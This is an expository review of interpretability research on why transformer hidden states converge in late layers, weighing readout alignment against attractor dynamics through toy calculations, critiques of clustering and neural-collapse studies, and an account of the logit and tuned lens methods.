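# Why hidden states converge in the late layers of transformers: alignment with the output projection or attractor dynamics

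## What converges in the late layers of a transformer, and how could it be explained?

A transformer language model uses a stack of layers to predict text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. After each layer, the model has a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token position, called the hidden state. Several research groups have reported that in the later layers, the hidden states of different prompts move closer together when the prompts lead to the same output or share a subject. Why this happens is unsettled. The layers may simply turn each state toward the direction that represents the next token, or they may pull states into stable regions that would exist regardless of the output step.

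A competent model continues both "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" with "Paris". It makes this prediction from the hidden state at the last position, which starts out as little more than the vector for "is" in the first prompt and "of" in the second. Attention, the part of a layer that carries information between positions, then adds information about France or the Eiffel Tower from earlier in the sentence. By the last layer, both states must give "Paris" the top score. The shift towards the next token happens late. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) reports that hidden states align with the input token in layers 0 to 6 and with the next token in layers 21 to 26. The two states therefore start out different and become alike in at least the one respect that determines the output. It is harder to tell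 whether they also become alike in other respects.

### From hidden state to next token

A layer does not replace the state it receives. It adds to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, and F is the sum of what attention and a small feed-forward network contribute. F also depends on the states at earlier positions, which the formula omits. The running sum is called the residual stream. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) explain in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* that, as a consequence, one can treat the hidden state of any layer as if it were the last and convert it into token scores. The lens methods in a later section use this conversion.

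The readout consists of two operations after the last layer. A final normalisation rescales the hidden state to a standard size. The unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, then gives each token a score, or logit, equal to the inner product of its row with the normalised state. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write this as p = softmax(W_U LN(h_L)), where h_L is the last hidden state, LN the normalisation and W_U the unembedding.

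A toy model shows all of it. Its vocabulary is Paris, London and Rome, its hidden states have two numbers each, and the rows of its unembedding are (2, 1) for Paris, (1, −1) for London and (−1, 1) for Rome. One late layer acts on the two prompts like this:

| | France prompt | Eiffel Tower prompt | Distance between them | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State before the layer | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | 3.16 | 90° |
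| Update from the layer | (7, 4) | (2, 4) | | |
| State after the layer | (8, 6) | (4, 3) | 5 | 0° |

A common form of normalisation divides a state by the root mean square of its entries. The root mean square is 7.07 for (8, 6) and 3.54 for (4, 3), so both states become (1.13, 0.85). Both prompts therefore have the same logits: 3.11 for Paris, 0.28 for London and −0.28 for Rome. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 91.5%, 5.4% and 3.1%.

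"Same output" can mean that two prompts share their full distribution over next tokens, as the toy prompts do, or only their top token. Real prompts seldom share the full distribution. For example, "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" leaves some probability for "light", and "The capital of France is" leaves some for "a". Such prompts share only the top token, a weaker condition that lets their hidden states differ more.

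The layer in the table also turned both states toward the row for Paris, a change called readout alignment. The cosine of the angle between state and row (1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular) rose from 0.8 to 0.98 for the France prompt and from 0.6 to 0.98 for the Eiffel Tower prompt.

### Depth as time

Describing a hidden state's trajectory treats depth as time, with each layer as one time step. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, interprets the update formula as a step of Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically, which repeatedly adds the current velocity to the current position. In this interpretation, tokens are particles and attention is the force between them. Hidden states can then be described in terms of fixed points, stability and attractors, concepts that physicists and engineers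 developed for pendulums and rotating machinery.

*Chaos in reason* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of trajectory in a language model that are easy to confuse. A vertical trajectory follows one token up through the layers, while a horizontal one stays at a fixed layer and follows the newest token as the model generates text. Late-layer convergence occurs along the vertical trajectory, whereas repetition loops, where a model repeats the same phrase again and again, occur along the horizontal one. A finding about one kind of trajectory is not evidence about the other.

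The analogy with a physical system is also looser than the vocabulary suggests. A pendulum obeys the same law at every instant, but each transformer layer has its own weights, so the rule of motion changes at every step. Transformers also have few layers, between 6 and about 100 according to Farid, who concludes that concepts defined by long-run behavior, including attractors, need finite-time versions. Until a later section gives a finite-time definition, "attractor" here means a region that nearby states move toward and return to after a disturbance.

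### Distance and angle

In the table the two states moved farther apart, from 3.16 to 5, while the angle between them closed from 90° to nothing. Did they converge? By angle yes, by distance no. The two measures are tied together by a formula that Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, use to explain why they can disagree:

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2‖x‖‖y‖ cos θ

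where ‖x‖ is the length of x and θ the angle between x and y. If states grow longer, the distance between them can grow even as they turn to face the same way.

Hidden states do grow longer through the layers. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, measured growth of about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL, which compounds to nearly a fivefold increase. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives a factor of 4.3 for GPT-2 small over the range of layers it analyses, 4.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 for Gemma-2-2B. Heimersheim and Turner favour the explanation that each layer receives only a normalised copy of the hidden state, which makes it hard to cancel old content exactly but easy to outweigh it with something slightly larger. They acknowledge that this is a guess. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, the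 length fell over part of the network.

Length also matters because the same update turns a long state less than a short one. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes this effect. An update of length 1 at right angles to a state of length 2 rotates it by 27°, but if the state has length 10, the rotation is under 6°. In eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, Lombardo and colleagues found that updates stay close to perpendicular to the stream at every depth but grow sharply toward the end, by up to ten times, which makes them large enough to turn even a long state. This contrasts with earlier observations, cited by Dar and colleagues, that the stream often barely changes in the last layers.

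Hidden states do not converge for prompts in general. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, took 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia text and compared their last-position states in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The distances between neighbouring states grew with depth, as did the lengths of the states. The average cosine between prompts stayed about flat, near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia. A cosine of 0.8 between our two Paris prompts would therefore be remarkable in Llama but ordinary in Pythia. Any claim that same-output trajectories converge has to compare them with other pairs in the same model at the same layer. Schulte and Rügamer left the last layer out of most of their plots because the final normalisation alters it drastically.

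Of the two measures, angle is the one that follows the prediction. Haim and McNamee compared pairs of states in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B with the next-token distributions those states led to. For tokens that differed from one text to the next, angles bore no relation to similarity of prediction in the early layers, and a clear positive one emerged in the late layers. Distances showed no stable relation. (When every text ended in the same full stop, both measures tracked the prediction increasingly well with depth, so the failure of distance is not universal.)

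They also intervened on the models during a task that asked which month comes a given number of months after another. Replacing the direction of the last state with the average direction for a different answer, while keeping its length, moved the model toward that answer in roughly the last third of the layers. Changing only the length had almost no effect. They argue that this is because the direction of the final state fixes how the logits compare with one another, while its length multiplies them all and so makes the distribution sharper or flatter. That argument leaves out the final normalisation, which removes the effect of the raw state's length entirely. This is why (8, 6) and (4, 3) gave identical probabilities above.

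### Two explanations

Readout alignment could explain convergence with few assumptions. Training rewards a model for giving the right token a high score, which requires a state that points along that token's row of the unembedding. Two states that point along the same row also point in similar directions, so states that predict the same token converge as a by-product. Lombardo and colleagues describe the last phase of processing, about a fifth of the depth on average, as one in which a few strong update directions put the winning token into a form aligned with its unembedding direction. Their evidence is correlational and concerns how single states relate to the readout, not whether pairs of states approach each other.

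The attractor explanation attributes convergence to the layers themselves. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) conjectures that the layers up to some depth, taken together, act as a contractive map, which brings points closer together, and send all prompts about one concept to the same set of states. Its example is a pair of questions about Gandalf and Mount Doom whose states nearly coincide at layer 24. This does little to settle the cause, since both prompts are questions and a model may well predict the same token after either.

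Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, also interpret late convergence as attractor-like. In three models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, prompts about animals, vehicles or emotions clustered by subject from the middle layers on, and the clustering disappeared when they shuffled the labels. But they grouped prompts by subject, not by predicted token, and measured unit-length states averaged over all positions of a prompt, so the result is only indirect evidence about trajectories that lead to the same output. They call their findings observational. The caption of another figure in the paper describes its values as mock data, which is a reason to treat the exact numbers with caution.

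Showing that an attractor exists requires pushing a state off course and checking whether it returns. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B and reported attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers. States displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered best. States displaced at layer 31, close to the top, ended far from their usual path, though they had hardly any layers left in which to return. This result is not evidence for attractors in the late layers.

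The explanations differ in what happens in directions the readout ignores. We can add such a direction to the toy example by giving each state a third number and every row of the unembedding a zero in that place. The third number is 3 for the France prompt and −3 for the Eiffel Tower prompt, as a trace of what each sentence was about, and the late layer leaves it unchanged. The states go from (1, 2, 3) and (2, −1, −3) to (8, 6, 3) and (4, 3, −3), and the angle between them falls from 130° to 48°. Measuring the full states would show strong convergence, even though the layer has removed nothing: the difference in the third number is 6 both before and after.

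Leaving the first two numbers out of the measurement can distinguish the two explanations. If readout alignment fully explains the convergence, it should disappear. If the layers pull states into regions that exist independently of the readout, the third numbers should also approach each other, say to 1 and −1. The same test applies to a real model, but the separation is less clean because tens of thousands of unembedding rows leave few directions that the readout ignores entirely.

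Both explanations can hold in one model. Layers could contract states toward a target that the readout defines, so that a disturbed state returns to the direction for "Paris". Because of the final normalisation, training can favour shrinking differences outside the output directions. In the three-number toy, a state of (4, 3, 0) gives Paris 95.5%, while (4, 3, 3) gives it 92.6%, because normalisation fixes the state's total length and the leftover 3 takes up part of it. A layer that removes such leftovers makes the model more confident and also brings the states of different prompts closer together. Convergence outside the output directions would therefore be evidence against pure readout alignment, but it would not rule out a role for the readout.

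The explanation for convergence matters for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these models, because it affects whether researchers can learn anything from late-layer geometry beyond the predicted tokens. If alignment explains all of the convergence, a cluster of late states is a cluster of predictions, and researchers could get the same map from the output probabilities. Any additional information would be in the differences that remain, such as the 3 and −3 that still distinguish France from the Eiffel Tower. If the layers also contract states in directions the output projection ignores, a cluster's position might reveal how the model has classified a prompt, beyond the next word, but the details that distinguish one prompt from another would be fading. The explanation also matters for attempts to control a model by editing its hidden states, since layers that pull states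 back after a disturbance would tend to undo a small edit before it reached the output.

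## Which studies report that hidden states converge?

Pandey and colleagues claim most directly that hidden states converge, as do Chytas and Singh in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*. Both papers sort prompts by topic. Other researchers have sorted prompts by the next token, which is the grouping readout alignment would predict, and found that states with the same next token do group together, but loosely.

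### Animals, vehicles and emotions

Pandey and colleagues wrote 150 short prompts and ran them through GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Only 30 of the prompts bear on convergence: ten about animals, ten about vehicles and ten about emotions. For each category and each layer l they calculated a convergence index:

CI(l) = D_between(l) − D_within(l)

D_within is the average distance between two prompts in the category, and D_between is the average distance from a prompt in the category to one outside it. The states all have length 1, so the index in effect compares angles, and its largest possible value is about 2.

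The index stays near zero in the early layers and starts to climb about halfway through each model. Averaged over the three categories, it peaks at 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.58 in TinyLlama and 0.53 in Qwen. The peaks occur at layers 9 to 10 of 12 in GPT-2, 17 to 19 of 22 in TinyLlama, and 23 to 24 of 28 in Qwen. The index must fall after these peaks, although the paper describes the rise as monotonic. The categories are therefore most distinct somewhat before the output.

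When they assigned the category labels at random, the peak dropped to 0.02 or 0.03. When they shuffled the order of the layers, the steady rise disappeared. They also ran untrained copies of the models, but they report only other measurements for these, such as how sharply a trajectory bends. Finally, they repeated the plots with three ways of projecting the states onto a plane, which checks the plots but not the index.

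The random labels make it very unlikely that the clusters arose by chance from which ten prompts were grouped together. The shuffled layers provide little further evidence, because shuffling would destroy the trend in any quantity that changes with depth.

A bigger problem is that the index subtracts the average distance within a category from the average distance to everything else, so it can rise even if prompts in the same category get no closer. Suppose the animal prompts lie 0.8 apart on average and 0.9 from everything else, which gives an index of 0.1. If a few layers later they still lie 0.8 apart but are 1.3 from everything else, the index rises to 0.5, although the animal prompts are no closer together on average. Random labels would bring the index back to zero in this case too, because they mix the groups. The paper's tables and curves give only the difference between the two distances,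 so readers cannot tell how much of the rise comes from prompts drawing together and how much from categories moving apart.

The same paper also reports some evidence that states move apart with depth. For 15 ambiguous words, such as "bank" by a river and "bank" for money, it compares the states produced in two contexts. In GPT-2, the distance between them grew from 0.11 to 0.67. The paper reports this as a 5.6-fold increase, although the two endpoints imply about sixfold. The figure for this result is also the one whose caption mentions mock data.

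Their usual measure, an average over all positions, is also not the state used to predict the next token. For single-word prompts, though, they take the state at the word itself. All nine examples they print for the category set are single words, including "cat", "ferry" and "grief", even though they describe their prompts as 5 to 15 tokens long. If the whole set is like this, the averaging matters less, but it is then unclear what output the prompts would share. A model given only "cat" has almost no context, and it might well spread its probability in a similar way after "dolphin". The animal cluster would then partly reflect similar output distributions. They report no predictions that would settle this.

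They acknowledge that their prompts cover a narrow range of language, that averaging hides what happens at individual positions, and that the results depend on ordinary distances in the model's coordinates. They don't mention that none of the four controls removes the directions that the unembedding uses, which is the most important limitation here. The index would be the same whether the categories differed inside or outside those directions.

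### Fictional worlds and the fitted contraction

Chytas and Singh started with 28 prompts, seven each about *The Lord of the Rings*, Narnia, *Star Wars* and Harry Potter. At layer 24 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, the prompts' hidden states form four clusters in a t-SNE plot, one for each world, although the prompts share almost no keywords. This method draws high-dimensional data on a plane and is designed to keep close neighbours close, but it distorts larger distances, so the gaps between clusters don't reliably show how far apart the states are.

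In the same model, books cluster at layer 18, programming languages at layer 19 and natural languages at layer 27. In Qwen2.5-7B, books cluster at layer 23 and programming languages at layer 22. Some clusters contain smaller ones. Arithmetic prompts group first by the number of digits, then by addition or subtraction, and then by the number to add or subtract.

They chose each layer by a rule much like the convergence index. They computed the mean state of each concept, took the average distance between those means, subtracted the average distance of states from their own concept's mean, and picked the layer with the largest result. The objection about groups moving apart therefore applies here too. The rule also always picks a layer for every family of concepts, whatever happens in the other layers. Layers 18 and 19 of 32 are hardly late, and clusters that stand out most at one layer may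 blur again before the output.

Their argument for contraction begins with the claim that the average distance between prompts of one concept is far smaller at the chosen layer than at layer 0, before any layer has acted. They give no values for either distance. The claim cannot hold for last-position states in their own leading example, a question about Gandalf and one about Mount Doom. Both end in a question mark, so both last positions start from the same vector and the initial distance is zero. The distances must therefore be computed from some other summary of each prompt, perhaps an average over its positions.

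They then model everything from layer 0 to the chosen layer l as a single simple map that acts k times in a row:

minimise Σ_j D( h_l(p_j), φᵏ(h_0(p_j)) ) over M, t and k, where φ(v) = Mv + t and ‖M‖ < 1

Here p_j is the j-th prompt about the concept, h_0 and h_l are its states at the two layers, and D is a measure of distance. The matrix M and the vector t define the map φ. The condition ‖M‖ < 1 makes φ contractive, so it has exactly one fixed point, and applying φ repeatedly moves every starting point toward that point. A single contractive map is the simplest iterated function system, which is a set of contractive maps applied repeatedly. Systems with several maps can have fractals as attractors, which is the paper's interpretation of clusters within clusters.

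They fitted one map to each concept and plotted its predictions next to the true states, but did not report the size of the error. Even an excellent fit would be little evidence that the layers themselves contract, because they required the map to be contractive.

The two Paris states from the toy model illustrate this. They started at (1, 2) and (2, −1), 3.16 apart and at right angles. If a stack of layers adds the vector (20, 0) to both, they end at (21, 2) and (22, −1). The angle between them falls to 8°, but they are still 3.16 apart, so the layers have not contracted anything. Yet applying the contractive map φ(v) = 0.99v + (20, 0) once to each starting state gives a point within 0.03 of its final state, a fit that would look like strong support for contraction.

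An even simpler map works for any tight cluster. If M is zero and t is the cluster's average, φ sends every starting point there in one step. The error is then the spread of the cluster, so a tighter cluster gives a better fit, however the cluster arose. The data also constrain the fit only weakly. Each state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so M and t together have almost 17 million free parameters, while seven prompts supply fewer than 29,000 numbers to match.

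Chytas and Singh support their reading with the collage theorem, which mathematicians developed for compressing images as fractals. Vacher (2026) gives the exact statement in *Deep Neural Networks as Iterated Function Systems and a Generalization Bound*. If a map T multiplies all distances by at most c < 1 and moves a point y by no more than ε, then y lies within ε/(1 − c) of the fixed point of T. The theorem assumes that T is a contraction, so it cannot show that T is one. When c is close to 1, the fixed point can also be very far from the data. In the toy example, c is 0.99 and the fixed point is (2000, 0), far from both states.

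The theorem suggests checking whether the fitted map leaves the cluster roughly where it is. Chytas and Singh mention that it should, but give no figure. Even with M set to zero, the map would pass this check for any tight cluster. Only perturbation experiments, which a later section covers, test the real layers.

Most of their paper is about applications, which are more convincing than the fit. They averaged the layer-16 states of toxic sentences, then subtracted that average from the hidden states while a Llama model rewrote such sentences. This lowered a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7. Adding the average for a programming language at layer 19 made the model translate code into that language. The cluster averages therefore influence what the model writes. But adding a vector can steer a model whether or not its layers pull states back toward anything, so these edits do not test for attractors.

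### Do the clusters follow the subject or the next token?

The clusters by fictional world are evidence against one simple form of readout alignment, in which states draw together only because their prompts have the same next token. If that were the reason, a question about Gandalf and a question about Aslan, the lion of Narnia, should share a cluster, because the model would begin both answers in much the same way, perhaps with a line break or "The". They are in separate clusters instead. Without the model's actual predictions, this argument is only plausible, but it would be an odd coincidence if the first word of the answer sorted prompts by fictional world.

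The arithmetic clusters point the same way. Prompts that all ask the model to subtract 2 lie together even though their answers differ.

None of this places the clusters outside the output directions. Chytas and Singh passed the average state of each world through the unembedding and listed the tokens with the highest scores:

| World | Some of the top tokens |
|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Harry, wizard, Hogwarts, London, £ |
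| *The Lord of the Rings* | Lord, Tolkien, Middle, Auckland, NZ |
| Narnia | Kingdom, Tolkien, British, Oxford, Aslan |
| *Star Wars* | Imperial, galaxy, Jedi, Skywalker, Force |

They interpret the tokens as the "essence" of each world, since some of them, such as the pound sign, occur in none of the prompts. The list also shows that the clusters differ at least partly in directions the unembedding reads. "Hogwarts" is unlikely to be the first word of an answer but likely to appear somewhere in it. A broader form of readout alignment could therefore account for the clusters, since by layer 24 the state might already point toward many words the model is likely to use soon, not just the next one. They did not check whether the clusters survive when the directions the unembedding reads are removed.

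Multiple-choice questions separate subject from output more cleanly, because questions about law and chemistry can have the same correct letter. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, used 9,181 questions on 57 subjects from MMLU, a standard knowledge test, and clustered the last-position states at every layer. With five worked examples in the prompt, the early layers of Llama 3 8B grouped the questions by subject. At layer 4, 75 of 77 clusters drew more than 80% of their members from one subject. Around layer 17 of 32, the number of clusters dropped abruptly from 60–70 to 10–20, and from there on the clusters reflected answer letters more than subjects. The late clusters separated the letters more clearly when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the task than when they only put examples in the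 prompt.

So the same prompts can cluster by subject in one part of the network and by output in another. The subject clusters appeared early here, but those for fictional worlds were clearest at layer 24. The tasks may explain the difference, because a model no longer needs information about the subject once it has selected "B", whereas its answer to an open question about Narnia has to stay on Narnia for several sentences.

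Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropy Cliffs*, found the change to be sudden in newer models as well. They too took the state at the last position of multiple-choice prompts and grouped the states by the letter of the correct answer. In each of five models they identified two adjacent layers between which most of the grouping appears. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with four worked examples in the prompt, they measured the following changes:

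| Model | Layers | Silhouette score | Match between clusters and letters | Accuracy of answers decoded at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 → 27 | −0.02 → 0.23 | 0.19 → 0.78 | 26% → 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23 → 24 | 0.02 → 0.27 | 0.16 → 0.88 | 33% → 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 → 17 | 0.00 → 0.11 | 0.25 → 0.62 | 47% → 89% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 → 15 | −0.01 → 0.07 | 0.08 → 0.39 | 29% → 71% |
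| Mistral-7B | 18 → 19 | 0.04 → 0.10 | 0.31 → 0.61 | 58% → 78% |

The adjusted Rand index measures the match, from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. The silhouette score compares a state's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. It is 0 when the two distances are equal and approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart. By this measure the groups are real but diffuse. Llama's score of 0.11 means that a state is on average only about a tenth closer to states with its own letter than to those with the nearest other letter.

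The clusters appear at the same layer where the answer becomes decodable, which is consistent with both readout alignment and an attractor for each letter. At the cliff, the variation between states suddenly concentrates in a few directions. When Coskun and colleagues spread the variation out again just after the cliff, the clusters failed to form properly and accuracy fell significantly.

*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) introduced two scores for classification prompts. Separability is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to tell the classes apart from the hidden states. Alignment measures how closely the states match the unembedding directions of the correct labels. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) repeated the measurements on three datasets covering film reviews, news topics and types of question. Separability peaked in the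 early-to-middle layers, while alignment rose sharply only in the final ones. But a linear classifier can separate two classes even when the states within each class are widely scattered, so high separability does not mean that states with the same label have converged. These results therefore leave open whether convergence comes before alignment or with it.

### How close do states with the same next token get?

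Multiple-choice letters are a special case, with about four possible outputs and a fixed format. For ordinary text, the relevant idea is neural collapse, an effect seen in image classifiers. Late in training, the last-layer states of all images in a class converge toward a single point. Pandey and colleagues describe neural collapse as a form of attractor dynamics and present their own results as a generalisation of it. If language models behaved this way, with each next token as a class, all contexts followed by "Paris" would have nearly the same final state.

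*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) tested this idea on hundreds of language models and reported that signs of neural collapse emerge with larger models and more training. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, came to a very different conclusion. For 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, Abrahao collected the states one layer before the last on Wikipedia text, grouped them by the token that actually came next, and split their total variance into three parts: variance among contexts with the same next token, variance among tokens of the same category, and variance among categories. (An algorithm formed the categories by grouping tokens with similar average states.)

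Knowing the next token tells you rather little about where the hidden state is just before the last layer. In 13 of the models, differences between contexts with the same next token accounted for 79 to 91% of the variance, and differences between categories accounted for 4 to 12%. The exception was GPT-2 XL, where contexts accounted for 69%, and Abrahao treats it as a degenerate case. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size, and they hardly changed when the number of tokens studied rose from about 500 to more than 24,000.

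This result excludes near-complete collapse onto one point per next token, at least up to the layer measured, but it does not refute convergence. Abrahao grouped states by the next token in the text, not the one the model predicted. "The" follows thousands of contexts in which a model would have predicted a different token, so part of the variance within a token reflects different predictions. The measurement also covers only one layer, and states could have converged considerably by then and still differ a great deal.

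Abrahao also proves a limit on how far states can converge by category. The proof covers categories of two tokens, where the context determines which one comes next. If the states were identical in every context, the model would make the same prediction each time. The states must therefore stay spread out along the directions the readout uses, by at least an amount proportional to the information the context carries about which token comes next. The extension to larger categories remains a conjecture. The result gives a reason to expect clusters of prompts on the same subject to stay loose in the late layers whenever those prompts need different next words.

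Only one of these studies constructed different prompts with the same next token. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and added the same ending to each. The ending was an instruction to complete a sentence about a quick brown fox that jumps over the lazy dog, cut off just before "dog" so that the next token is always the same. They then measured the smallest distance between any two prompts' last-position states. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.046 after the first layer, 0.73 halfway through and 6.2 at the end. The distance grew just as steeply in Mistral-7B and Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. It also grew steeply for translation and addition prompts that had the same answer and differed only in a separator, such as an arrow in place of a colon.

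This growth is weak evidence against convergence because the experiment was designed to test whether two prompts can ever produce exactly the same state. The researchers report the smallest distance among millions of pairs, not an average, and they report no angles, so part of the growth may only reflect longer state vectors. They also have no comparison group of similar prompts with different next tokens. Most importantly, the fox prompts all end in "lazy" after the same run of words, so their last-position states are almost identical at the start and have almost no room to converge. The growth probably reflects attention bringing in the differences between the Wikipedia passages.

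Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that, for almost all weights, two different prompts never give exactly the same last state. This is compatible with contraction, since the distance between two states can halve at every layer without reaching zero.

Another difficulty is that prompts with a long common ending can have similar states simply because the model has read the same recent words. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) concerns two different prompts followed by the same long text. Under the theorem's assumptions, the original prompt's influence on the next token fades as the shared text grows, and experiments show its trace in the hidden states fading too. This convergence happens along the text, not from layer to layer. A clean test of same-output convergence would need prompts with different endings and subjects that lead to the same full distribution, along with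 matched prompts that lead to different ones. None of these studies used such a set. The closest substitute is Haim and McNamee's finding that late-layer angles track the similarity of predictions, but they compared pairs of all kinds instead of selecting pairs with matching outputs.

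## What do the logit lens and the tuned lens show about how predictions form?

Unlike clustering studies, which compare hidden states with one another, lens methods compare each state with the model's output. They convert the state after every layer into a distribution over next tokens, which gives a series of provisional predictions that ends with the real one. In most models, these predictions approach the final distribution over roughly the second half of the network. However, the prediction for each prompt can settle while the hidden states of different prompts stay far apart.

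### Reading an unfinished state

Every layer adds its update to the residual stream, so the final logits depend on the state after any layer l plus all the updates still to come:

logits = W_U LN( h(l) + F(h(l)) + F(h(l+1)) + … + F(h(L−1)) )

The logit lens sets those later updates to zero:

LogitLens(h(l)) = W_U LN( h(l) )

In the toy model, we can apply the lens to the two Paris states before the late layer acts. For the France prompt, whose state is (1, 2), the lens gives Paris 84% and Rome 13%. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, at (2, −1), it gives Paris and London 49% each. The late layer then raises Paris to 91.5% for both prompts.

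Researchers usually measure the gap between a lens reading q and the final distribution p with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the result is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Before the late layer, it is 0.09 bits for the France prompt and 0.69 bits for the Eiffel Tower prompt.

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. The post mainly examined a 48-layer GPT-2 model as it processed part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The early layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind. By the middle layers, the eventual top token usually ranked high, and the remaining layers refined the order. After "an aut", for example, the lens gave "oreceptor" in some layers before changing to the correct "oregressive". The KL divergence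 from the final output fell smoothly after the first layer.

One exception in the post was a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the last layers. The model must have carried the information needed to copy the word all along, in a form the lens could not decode.

The logit lens is not guaranteed to work. According to nostalgebraist, it succeeded because residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the state unchanged, while weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over one large one. Both tend to keep information in the same format from layer to layer. But a model could perform the same computation with its intermediate states rotated. Suppose an earlier layer of the toy model stored the state (8, 6) rotated by 90°, as (−6, 8). The logit lens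 would then give Rome a probability of 91%, although rotating the state back would recover the Paris prediction exactly.

### Where the logit lens fails

Such misreadings were common. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token. An earlier fix by nostalgebraist, which applied the last transformer layer before the readout, helped only partly.

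Early layers may decode to the input token partly because the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) gives this explanation for Mamba, a recurrent language model whose early layers also decode to the input token. Sharing the matrix can't fully explain the effect, because GPT-2 shares it too and its early layers almost never looked like the input.

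Even where the readings look sensible, they can be biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens distribution and the final output distribution over many positions in a text, then measured the KL divergence between the two averages. An unbiased lens would score zero, even if its predictions for individual tokens were uncertain. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The same measure gives 0.0068 bits between the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ in size by a factor of 75. With a bias that large, much of the change in the readings from layer to layer is a correction of the lens's own error and is unrelated to the prompt.

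Belrose and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to representational drift, meaning that different layers represent the same feature differently. They compared the covariance matrices of the layers of Pythia 12B, which record how the entries of the hidden state vary together. Two entries with very large variance, which appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison. After the researchers removed them, the matrices were steadily less similar the farther apart the layers were. The covariance often changed sharply at the final layer, whose format the readout is fitted to.

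### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both problems. The later updates do not average to zero, so Belrose and colleagues first replaced the zero in the logit lens with a constant vector b_l, learned separately for each layer. They then added a learned matrix A_l, which converts the format of layer l to that of the last layer:

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens( A_l h(l) + b_l )

The pair (A_l, b_l) is called the translator. In the rotated toy example, the right translator has A_l equal to the matrix that rotates states back by 90° and b_l equal to zero.

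The model stays frozen during training. The translator starts as the identity, so the tuned lens initially matches the logit lens. Training then minimises KL(final distribution ‖ tuned-lens distribution) over ordinary text for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The target is the model's own output rather than the actual next token, so the translator cannot lower its loss by using information in the state that the model does not use.

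The main measure of success was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss on the true next token. A perplexity of 20 means that the predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout, and its perplexity fell with each successive layer. The tuned lens also had much less bias. Paulo and colleagues later found the same steady fall in Mamba and RWKV, which are recurrent networks but have a residual stream, as transformers do. The steady fall therefore does not depend on anything peculiar to transformers.

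Belrose and colleagues also applied translators to layers they had not trained them on. In Pythia 12B, this usually made predictions only slightly worse when the layers were close together. The more similar the two layers' covariance matrices were, the less the predictions worsened (rank correlation −0.78). This supports the idea that drift is mostly a gradual change of format. Fine-tuning seems to change the format very little. When a lens trained on LLaMA 13B was applied to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, the divergence increased by at most 0.3 bits per byte.

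A learned lens might use features that correlate with the output but play no part in producing it. To check for this, the researchers searched for the direction in the hidden state whose erasure changed the lens output most, then repeated the search, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to the earlier ones. Erasing a direction means replacing the state's component along it with that component's average over the data. They then erased the same directions in the running model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction strongly affected the lens without also affecting the model. However, directions that the lens hardly used still had some effect on the model's output.

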